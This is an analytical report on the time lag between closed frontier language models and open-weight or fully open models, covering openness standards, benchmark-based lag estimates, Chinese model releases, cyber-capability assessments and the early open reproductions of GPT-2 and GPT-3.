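# How quickly public, academic and non-US groups openly reproduce frontier language models

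## What counts as reproducing a model, and how a lag is measured

A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict text, using trillions of words, and then to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. The most capable ones, called frontier models, come mainly from a few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to the models but keep the models themselves private. Universities, non-profits and publicly funded consortia, many of them outside the United States, also build language models. Some publish the finished model along with its training data, code and training recipe, so outsiders can study how it was made and, with enough computing power, rebuild it.

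The lag between these groups and the leading companies can be measured in months, but the result depends heavily on what counts as open, as a reproduction and as catching up, all terms that people use loosely.

### What training leaves behind

Developers train a model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which they collect text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's billions of parameters, or weights, until it predicts each next token well. Post-training then makes the model usable. It includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

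Pretraining produces the filtered text, the code that filtered it, the training code with its settings, a base model, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It also produces logs of what went wrong and what the engineers changed in response. Meta published these logs for OPT, a 2022 model, but not everything needed to rebuild it. Post-training adds smaller datasets, more code and the final weights.

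*Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), sorts models by how much of each one is public. A closed model, such as Claude or GPT, is available only through its maker's service. With an open-weight model, such as Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi, anyone can download the final weights and run them. A fully open model, which Lambert calls "open source", also comes with its training data and code. Some releases fall in between. For example, NVIDIA publishes a good part, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models.

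### Three standards of openness

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, published a separate definition for AI in 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the parameters, the complete code for data processing and training, and "data information", which means enough detail about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The data themselves can stay private if the developer has no right to share them. The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share open data, say where to find public data, say where to obtain data that others can get (sometimes for a fee), and describe unshareable data, such as medical records, in enough detail that a hospital could assemble an equivalent set from its own patients.

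OSI does not require developers to release all their training data, partly because the law often lets them train on a text without letting them pass it on. Requiring all the data would therefore confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Critics reply, correctly, that nobody can fully reproduce a model without all its training data. OSI hardly disputes this, because its aim was to protect the freedom to modify a system, and people can modify a model without its original corpus. Volunteers who tried out the definition found that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 met it, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it covered came with the data recipe that OSI requires.

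Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who launched the European Open Source AI Index, think openness should be measured by degree across many components, like press freedom, rather than by a pass mark. They grade each model on 15 features of availability, documentation and access. The index grades the data and weights of the base model separately from those of the model people use, so a team that fine-tunes somebody else's model can earn credit for its own data and code even if the base model's data are secret. Skywork-OR1, whose makers started from DeepSeek's reworking of a Qwen model, ranked fifteenth in the August 2026 list, ahead of Minerva, which a group at Sapienza University in Rome pretrained itself.

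*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026), a University of Waterloo effort to build search models from scratch, sets a stricter rule. It represents training as a graph of artifacts (a corpus, a dataset, a set of weights) connected by the computations that turn some artifacts into others. A model is fully open and sovereign only if every artifact and computation upstream of it is public and free of proprietary dependencies. Skywork-OR1 fails this test, as does any other model built from open weights whose pretraining data is not public. Lin and colleagues stop tracing at corpora that researchers already share and know, since the text ultimately comes from countless authors on the web.

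Lin and colleagues leave open how to treat synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote. Such data can raise a model's ability considerably, and the model that wrote it is often proprietary. They suspect that it matters whether the proprietary model contributed once, to a fixed dataset that anyone can now download, or whether training needs continued access to it. They also distinguish openness from sovereignty, by which they mean control. A frontier company controls every step of its training and publishes none of it, while a public recipe gives little control to an institution that cannot afford the computers.

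The Greenhouse rule on base models is the right one for timing how quickly outsiders catch up. The speed at which a group produces a good fine-tune of Qwen reflects how fast it can adapt Alibaba's work, and is poor evidence of how fast it could have built Qwen itself.

### Matching size, matching ability, rerunning the training

People say that a group has "reproduced" a model when it has done any of three quite different things.

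The easiest kind of reproduction to verify is matching a model's size, measured by its number of parameters. But size is a weak guide to anything else about the model. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, both from the Chinese company Z.ai, each have 744 billion parameters, yet GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher on a widely used index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026).

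Matching a model's ability means reaching the same scores, whatever the size and method. A group that does this from published materials has reproduced the model in the useful sense of the word. Outsiders can do no more than this with a closed model, because the company keeps the data and code private.

A rerun repeats the identical training from the original data, code and settings. The new weights will still differ from the old, because hardware, software versions and the order of parallel calculations all introduce small variations. Lin and colleagues therefore require only that benchmark results be comparable within a reasonable range, and they admit that "reasonable" is a judgement. Full openness makes a rerun possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone has tried one. Lin and colleagues started some of their own experiments from a checkpoint by the researcher Andrej Karpathy and trusted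 the published recipe without running it. Results can also be reproduced without openness, for example by two organisations that exchange data under a confidentiality agreement.

### How ability becomes a number

Working out when one model matched another's ability requires a score that covers many models over several years. Single benchmarks work poorly for this because models soon reach the top of them. Lag estimates therefore rely mostly on two composite scores.

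The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical model behind it, which estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each benchmark together on a single scale. Two systems can therefore be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so a score of 150 means nothing alone, but a ten-point difference should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

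The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test results. Version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm replaces tests that have become too easy for models, so scores from different versions cannot be compared. VentureBeat reported that the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when version 4.0 came out, though no model had become worse. For comparisons over time, the firm has a separate Progress Index. According to the firm's *AI Trends*, this index estimates general ability across its evaluations using item response theory, a method from educational testing that accounts for the difficulty of each question.

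### What a match costs in compute

The usual estimate of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters at work on each token and D is the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program works out how to correct it.

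For example, Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model that Alibaba updated in July 2025, is a mixture of experts, so it uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by 6 × 22 billion gives about 36 trillion training tokens. With the same number of tokens, using all 235 billion parameters in the formula would give 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten times too much.

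A newer model can be more capable than an older one trained with more compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the original March 2023 version has an ECI score of 126. The Qwen model scores 146 with less than a quarter of that compute. Later developers have better methods and data, so they need less compute to match an old model's ability. The formula covers only the final training run and omits the project's other work, such as failed experiments and generating synthetic data.

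### The lag and its bias

The capability lag at a score S is the date when a model of some kind (open-weight, say) first reached S, minus the date when a closed model first reached S:

lag(S) = T_open(S) − T_closed(S)

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies this method to every open-weight model that beat all its open predecessors on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. In June 2026 the newest was GLM-5.2, which scored 51. Z.ai released the model's weights on 16 June (Willison, 2026). The first closed model to reach that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, so the lag is 103 days, or 3.4 months.

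On the same day, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Anthropic had suspended access to it on 12 June after a US government directive, so the best closed model available was Claude Opus 4.8, at 56 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Neither score affects the lag, which is counted from the date when a closed model first reached 51. GLM-5.2 would still have been 3.4 months behind if Fable 5 had scored 90.

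The lag in months can stay constant while the distance in points grows. If closed models gain r points a month and open models trail by L months, the distance is r × L points. A distance of nine points and a lag of 3.4 months therefore imply a gain of about 2.6 points a month. If closed models doubled that pace and the lag stayed at 3.4 months, the distance would grow to 18 points.

For a score that no open model has reached, we know only the minimum lag. In mid-June 2026, that minimum was about a week for a score of 60, which Fable 5 had just reached. An average of past lags includes only the waits that have ended, and the slowest are the most likely to be missing. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Progress Index, and its figures imply that an open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had passed Fable 5 by 4 November at the latest. That is up to 148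 days after Fable 5's release, or nearly five months, whereas the June figure might have suggested three and a half. The comparison is rough because the two indices differ.

Several other choices move the result:

- **The date.** Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, by Raschka's count, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because a lag keeps growing until the next open release. Moonshot had offered the model through its own service since 23 October, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Counting from then gives 52 days.
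- **The rule for a match.** Epoch AI measured the lag on every day from January to late May 2026 and found an average of four months for open-weight models. It counted a match unless the closed model was significantly better. When it required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, four months became six.
- **The test.** DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by 2.2 months in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. In the comments on *How far behind are open models*, which takes a different approach, two writers agreed on pairing it with closed models about five months older.
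- **The spacing of closed releases.** GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, Epoch AI found. An open model from just after that year that fell slightly short of GPT-4 would have been over a year behind, and one that slightly beat it would have been almost level.

Most of the known errors make the lag look too short. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. Companies with closed models also hold some of them back, so an ability may exist well before it is first shown publicly.

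### Two legs

The total lag for a fully open model is the time from the first closed model at a given score to the first open-weight model at that score, plus the time from there to the first fully open one. The two lags can be added if both are measured at the same score on the same index, but published figures seldom are. Analysts usually measure the open-weight lag near the top of the current range, where the new releases are, while fully open models may be passing scores that open-weight models reached long before. Adding the 3.4-month open-weight lag at a score of 51 to a fully open lag measured at a score of 30 would not give the total lag at either score.

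The legs are also not independent. Developers of fully open models can use open-weight models to write or filter their training data, so a quick first leg may shorten the second. The second leg is sometimes zero because the first downloadable model to reach a score was fully open. If no fully open model has reached the score yet, the second leg has a start date but no end date.

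## Chinese open-weight models and their lag behind closed models

The first part of the lag, between closed models and ones that anyone can download, now depends mostly on four Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Until mid-2024, Meta's Llama and other Western models were the leading open-weight models, and Chinese models were further behind. Since then, the lag has been almost the same for Chinese models alone as for all open-weight models, according to a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks.

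Outsiders can run these models but not rebuild them, because the companies keep the training data to themselves.

### What the companies publish and what they keep

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, its December 2024 model, gives the parameter count (671 billion, with 37 billion active per token), the number of training tokens (14.8 trillion) and the chip-hours used. Applying the usual formula to these figures gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI labels that entry "confident", but it labels as "speculative" its entries for GPT-5 and for Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba offers only through its own service.

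The companies also describe their designs. Moonshot has explained the main components of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model announced in July 2026. One of them, attention residuals, lets each layer of the network draw selectively on earlier groups of layers, whereas a standard network adds every layer's output to a running total. Any other developer can copy this design, which let a model in Moonshot's experiments match a standard one while using 20 percent less training compute.

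None of the four publishes the text it trained on or its post-training material, and post-training accounted for much of the progress in 2026. Z.ai used the same base model for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2 and credits post-training with every gain, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro is also Kimi K3 with further post-training, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). Outsiders have tried to reproduce this kind of training openly since DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but they have had to assemble their own tasks.

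Many of those tasks are environments, which are simulated software projects or offices where a model attempts a job and a program scores the result. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes a market where the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and the companies trailing them, often Chinese, later buy the same ones at a steep discount. Lambert thinks that people who attribute Chinese progress mainly to distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) overlook this trade. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's gains to the model's architecture. Without the training data, outsiders cannot establish how much environments, distillation and architecture each contributed.

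### Three to six months on composite scores

In October 2025 Epoch AI measured how long the best open-weight models had taken to match the best closed models' scores on its Capabilities Index (ECI) since January 2023. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI rounded it to three. The average gap in scores was seven points. Epoch AI counted a slightly lower score as a match if the difference was statistically insignificant, so DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, counted as matching GPT-4, with 126, after about 14 months.

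In its second estimate, from May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at four months and eight points on the index. The lag is six months if an open-weight model must actually score higher than a closed one to count as having caught up. For the four-month figure, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

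That rule is generous, and the gap in points suggests that six months is a better estimate of the lag in early 2026 than four. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points represent about seven months of progress. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, between GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5).

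By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind closed models, according to Raschka, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was almost six months behind.

In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) describes a lull of more than two months after Kimi K3, when new Chinese models attracted little notice while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models. The Chinese lag on the Artificial Analysis index had reached 12 points by late October. K3.1 Pro ended the lull and cut the lag to three points.

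### How one model can be two months behind, or seven

At least five groups have compared Z.ai's June 2026 model, GLM-5.2, with earlier closed models. Two of them are Z.ai itself and Artificial Analysis, which used its own index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the model on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, used four benchmarks of agentic work, meaning long tasks such as programming and research that a model carries out by itself.

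| Source | Test | Closed model of similar ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Standard coding benchmarks | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 or less |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Agentic benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
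| CAISI | All its benchmarks combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |

The developer's own figure for the lag is the shortest, and the gap between estimates is wider for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months older. CAISI (2026) committed to its benchmarks in advance and found V4 Pro closest to GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

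On well-known public tests, CAISI's results are similar to DeepSeek's. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 91 percent for Opus 4.6, and was slightly ahead on three sets of competition mathematics problems. It fell behind on tests whose questions developers cannot download. On PortBench, where a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. On the restricted version of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, V4 Pro scored 46 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 63 percent.

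The study of 17 benchmarks found this difference on a larger scale. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, it measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so, which gave about 110 intervals. The lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

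The most likely explanation is that the models are tuned more closely to public tests, as Epoch AI also suspects. Developers may do this without cheating, by training on tasks that resemble the tests, or they may fail to filter the test questions out of their training data. Lambert presumes that Chinese companies focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, because they want to appear close behind the leaders. But Lambert considers the models strong and calls it naive to attribute their success to this focus on benchmarks.

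Hosting could explain part of the difference. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty settings there can make a model perform worse than it should. But CAISI ran V4 Pro itself, checked its settings by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on the science questions, and still found an eight-month lag.

The two groups of tests also differ in difficulty, not just secrecy. Current models find the mathematics sets so easy that their scores barely differ, while PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 leave plenty of room for improvement. V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI has made public, scoring 32 percent to Opus 4.6's 46 percent. On two of the private benchmarks in the larger study, closed models may have had an unfair advantage, since OpenAI had access to the problems in one and companies had seen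 some of the problems in the other when testers ran their models. An estimated lag of eight to ten months may therefore be somewhat too long, but four to six months is probably too short for work that resembles no popular benchmark.

The true lag is longer still, because closed labs finish models before releasing them. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They also suppose that Anthropic finished Mythos, the model behind Claude Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Fable's release. If so, an open-weight model that matched Fable 148 days after its release was 262 days behind the finished model, or nearly nine months instead of five. The correction is smaller in practice, because Moonshot also needs time between training a model and publishing it.

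### The lag in cybersecurity

Governments watch the lag in hacking ability most closely. A company can monitor how customers use a closed model and cut them off, but it can do neither once a model's weights are public. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from short tasks that test individual skills, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step. AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it rests on few networks. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months. Its *Open-weight models* names GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability, matching the level closed models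 had reached six to seven months earlier.

A jump in the capabilities of closed models may explain the longer figure. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances AISI had recorded. The open-weight models AISI tested for its July estimate matched closed models from before that jump, and AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the newer ones.

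Moonshot's Kimi K3 hadn't caught up with the best closed models by the end of July. On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it much weaker at hacking than the best American models. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for those models. When given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never took full control, while the best models did so on about 20.

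### Is the gap closing?

Analysts disagree about whether the lag has grown or shrunk since DeepSeek-R1, and both sides have data. Cloutier and colleagues argue that it is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic work), each with its own benchmarks, and find that open-weight models catch up with the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the previous one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows a similar fall on the Artificial Analysis index, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in spring 2026.

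The study of 17 benchmarks, by contrast, found that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since on both public and private tests. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag also rose, from three months to four, but this is weak evidence of widening because four months is well inside the interval around the first estimate and the two estimates were calculated differently.

Doubleword's *Prediction*, a company analysis of 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, found that the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, but it rose moderately on most other measures. An index that gives more weight to coding will therefore tend to show the gap closing.

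Much of the remaining disagreement about whether the gap is closing comes from the starting point. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. R1 followed on 20 January 2025 and crossed several of the same thresholds, so the study of 17 benchmarks records a lag of 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues found R1 still 12 points short on their composite score and date the catch-up to an improved version from May 2025, a lag of 8.5 months. The next lags they report are 4.8 months for Kimi K2.6 to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and six months for GLM-5.2 to pass GPT-5.2. On these figures, the gap is closing if the first lag was 8.5 months and widening slightly if it was 4.3.

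The evidence for steady halving is also weaker than it appears. Three eras give only two changes to compare, and the drop from 8.5 months to six is less than a third. DeepSeek-V3's long lag depends on which index is used. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, V3 scored 132.3, and the first closed models to score higher had come out 3.5 months earlier rather than 9.8.

The evidence fits a lag that has risen and fallen since R1, with no lasting trend outside coding. The lag grows when a closed company makes an advance, then shrinks after a single strong open-weight release. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* described the model of that name as the closest open models had come to the frontier since R1, which implies they had fallen further behind in between.

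Lambert expects open models to have a harder time keeping up as the closed companies move into accounting, law and healthcare, where far less training material is public than in programming. He thinks open models can still keep up as long as somebody can build a training environment that mirrors the test.

### What could end the supply

Companies choose whether to release these models openly, and they have reasons to stop. By CAISI's figures, Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026. A company valued at about 600 times its annual revenue will face pressure to charge for its best model.

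Alibaba already keeps some of its models closed, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Outsiders have lost little as a result so far. Qwen3-Max scored slightly lower on the ECI than an open-weight Qwen model from two months earlier, and Moonshot published the weights of the stronger Kimi K2.6 within three weeks of Qwen 3.6 Plus. While several companies compete, one can stop releasing weights without ending the supply of open models. Companies could also keep releasing weights but wait longer to do so. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after it began offering the model through its own service, and it has no obligation to be as quick next time.

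American companies are also trying to prevent distillation. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro after they had strengthened their defences, and 佘 takes this as proof that Chinese models do not depend on distillation. The release shows that the defences have not stopped progress, but Moonshot may still have trained on American models' outputs that it collected earlier or obtained by getting around the defences.

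The Chinese government could also restrict releases. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

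The exemption protects models that people have already downloaded. A new model is not yet public, so if its technology is on the list, publishing the weights could require a licence, and officials can refuse even a simplified licence. Foreigners could still use the same model through its maker's service, so the draft would treat a closed Chinese model more leniently than an open one. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 19 days after the government published the draft.

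## GPT-2 and GPT-3, the first models to be openly reproduced

Students and volunteers were copying OpenAI's models from published descriptions years before Chinese companies led in open-weight models. They took six months to copy GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, and more than two years to copy GPT-3, announced in May 2020. The exact date of the GPT-3 copy depends on how much training data a developer must publish for a model to count as fully open.

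### GPT-2, copied in six months

OpenAI made GPT-2 in four sizes. In February 2019 it published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion, to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the two middle sizes in May and August and the largest in November. It kept the training text private.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 in August, before OpenAI released the original. *OpenGPT-2* argued that delaying a release protects the public only if the model is hard to copy, and that GPT-2 was not, since the two students had copied it with no experience in language modelling.

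The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that other researchers had already released, and barely changed its settings. For data, they followed OpenAI's description and collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They then removed duplicates, non-English pages and Wikipedia. They had to guess some of the filtering rules because OpenAI hadn't published them. When OpenAI later released a sample of its data, it included shorter documents than the students had kept.

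Google provided the cloud computing for the training, worth about $50,000. On most test texts, OpenGPT-2 had a similar perplexity to GPT-2, meaning that it predicted the next word about equally well. The students ran these tests themselves and could not get OpenAI to clarify how it had run its own, so the comparison is approximate.

In 2019, Connor Leahy, who co-founded the volunteer group EleutherAI the following year, also tried to copy the largest GPT-2 but found the work harder. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy called Google's documentation "a god damn Kafkaesque nightmare".

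The students' dataset, OpenWebText, stayed in use longer than their model. In April 2023 people were still downloading the dataset almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

### EleutherAI's smaller versions of GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI sold access to the model but never released the weights.

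EleutherAI set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. It released GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, in March 2021, ten months after GPT-3. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed in June 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022. EleutherAI trained all of them on the Pile, a public collection of text that its volunteers had assembled.

GPT-NeoX-20B was fully open and, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), the largest dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with public weights at the time. EleutherAI trained it on just twelve servers and did not try to copy GPT-3's design exactly. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) lists three differences: GPT-NeoX-20B encodes the order of words in another way, runs two parts of each layer at the same time to save computing time, and does not use the sparse layers that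 alternate with dense ones in GPT-3.

Black and colleagues found that their model, GPT-NeoX-20B, improved far more than similarly sized GPT-3 models when the prompt contained five worked examples. But it did not match the full GPT-3, which was almost nine times larger.

### Two models of GPT-3's size

Meta released OPT-175B on 3 May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, under a licence that forbids commercial use, according to *OPT* (2022). It was the largest of nine OPT models, and researchers had to request it from Meta. *μ-MoE* (2025) lists public download names only for the other eight.

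Meta also published the logbook of its engineers, who spent about two months training the model on 992 NVIDIA A100 chips. Hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. When the model's prediction error jumped, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with smaller adjustments to the weights. Outsiders still couldn't repeat the run, because Meta did not publish the assembled training data.

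BigScience released the other model, BLOOM, in July 2022. This open collaboration began with the company Hugging Face and French researchers in natural language processing. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and hundreds of them contributed directly to the model, its data or its tools, according to the *BLOOM* paper (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022). The French public bodies GENCI and IDRIS provided the computing time on Jean Zay, a government-funded supercomputer near Paris. BigScience valued this grant at about €3 million.

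BigScience trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 366 billion tokens. Training used about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fifth more than GPT-3 required. The run took three and a half months on 384 A100 chips and used 1.08 million chip-hours. One or two chips failed each week, but spare machines took over automatically, and the prediction error spiked only once.

Le Scao and colleagues estimate that BLOOM's final training run caused 37 percent of the project's emissions from computing, and that trial runs and testing caused most of the rest. So a group with only enough computing time for the final run could not have built BLOOM.

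### How OPT and BLOOM scored against GPT-3

In November 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a comparison of 30 models. They gave every model the same prompts on 16 core tasks in English, such as answering questions and summarising news, and counted how often each model beat the others.

OPT-175B was the most accurate open model overall. BLOOM was near the bottom of the top ten, which also included the original GPT-3. Le Scao and colleagues describe BLOOM's results in HELM as roughly level with GPT-3's and behind OPT's. By this measure, Meta had surpassed GPT-3 after 23 months and BigScience had roughly matched it after 25.

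The models' ranking changed from task to task. In summarising news articles, OPT scored 15.6 on a measure of overlap with human summaries, while GPT-3 scored no more than 14. In detecting toxic comments, BLOOM was right about 61 percent of the time, GPT-3 at most 53 percent and OPT 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

Small differences in these scores mean little because the scores depend heavily on the prompt. On one set of questions, GPT-3 scored 38, 61 or 64 out of 100 depending on which worked examples the prompt contained. On the same questions, BLOOM's score fell from around 60 percent to 8.5 percent when the testers changed the prompt's format.

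OpenAI also had a newer model, text-davinci-002, which won more than 90 percent of its comparisons with other models. The best open model was usually within five points of the best closed one on a given task, but further behind on tests of factual knowledge and on searching for relevant passages. The HELM team's *Language Models are Changing AI* (Bommasani, Liang and Lee, 2022) described the improvement in open models over the previous year as dramatic.

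### Why equal size did not bring equal ability

Liang and colleagues found that larger models did better within one developer's family, but size predicted performance poorly across families. Two models with about 52 billion parameters, from Anthropic and Cohere, ranked above BLOOM, while a 100-billion-parameter model from the Russian company Yandex won less than a quarter of its comparisons. In programming, BLOOM solved 15.5 percent of problems on the first attempt, and GPT-NeoX-20B, with about a ninth of the parameters, solved 15.4 percent.

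BLOOM's multilingual training explains part of its weakness in HELM. BigScience trained it on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and only 30 percent of its corpus, ROOTS, is English. That suggests roughly 110 billion tokens of English, whereas GPT-3's 300 billion tokens were overwhelmingly English. HELM tested only English, so its results don't reflect BLOOM's abilities in other languages. In translation from Arabic to English, for example, BLOOM scored 40 points, compared with 26 for a much smaller specialist translation model.

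All the models of this size had also been trained on too little text. While BLOOM was in training, researchers at DeepMind published evidence that developers were making models too large for the amount of data they used, and that about 20 tokens per parameter would be better. GPT-3 had 1.7 and BLOOM finished with 2.1. To reach 20, BLOOM would have needed about 3.5 trillion tokens, ten times what BigScience had collected. BigScience added 25 billion tokens by repeating some of its data.

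BigScience also accepted some loss of performance to make training more stable. Its trials with a 104-billion-parameter model had broken down, and adding a processing step at the model's input helped. The team kept this step in BLOOM even though its experiments showed that it hurt performance on tasks without worked examples. Le Scao and colleagues suspect that the number format used for the final run may have made the step unnecessary, but with a single large allocation of computing time, they could not easily test this at full size.

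Post-training probably explains more of text-davinci-002's lead. It and Anthropic's model were the only large instruction-tuned models in HELM, and both were among the three most accurate. Open groups knew such training helped. BigScience fine-tuned BLOOM on 83 datasets of tasks with instructions, and the resulting model, BLOOMZ, did much better on several tests where BLOOM had scored close to chance. But OpenAI had not published how it trained text-davinci-002, so other groups could not copy the method directly.

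### When a fully open model matched GPT-3

BLOOM is the earliest candidate for a fully open reproduction, but BigScience could distribute only 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS, the model's training corpus. Licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original owners prevented it from sharing the others, though researchers could apply to study them. BigScience did release the weights, the code and a detailed description of the data.

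If that is open enough, a fully open model matched GPT-3 in July 2022, 25 months after GPT-3 came out. If all the training data must be public, no model in HELM counts as a fully open match. GPT-NeoX-20B's data was public, but the model has only 20 billion parameters, and every model that clearly won more often than it lost in HELM had at least 50 billion. By this stricter standard, the lag was therefore probably more than 29 months, the time between GPT-3 and HELM.

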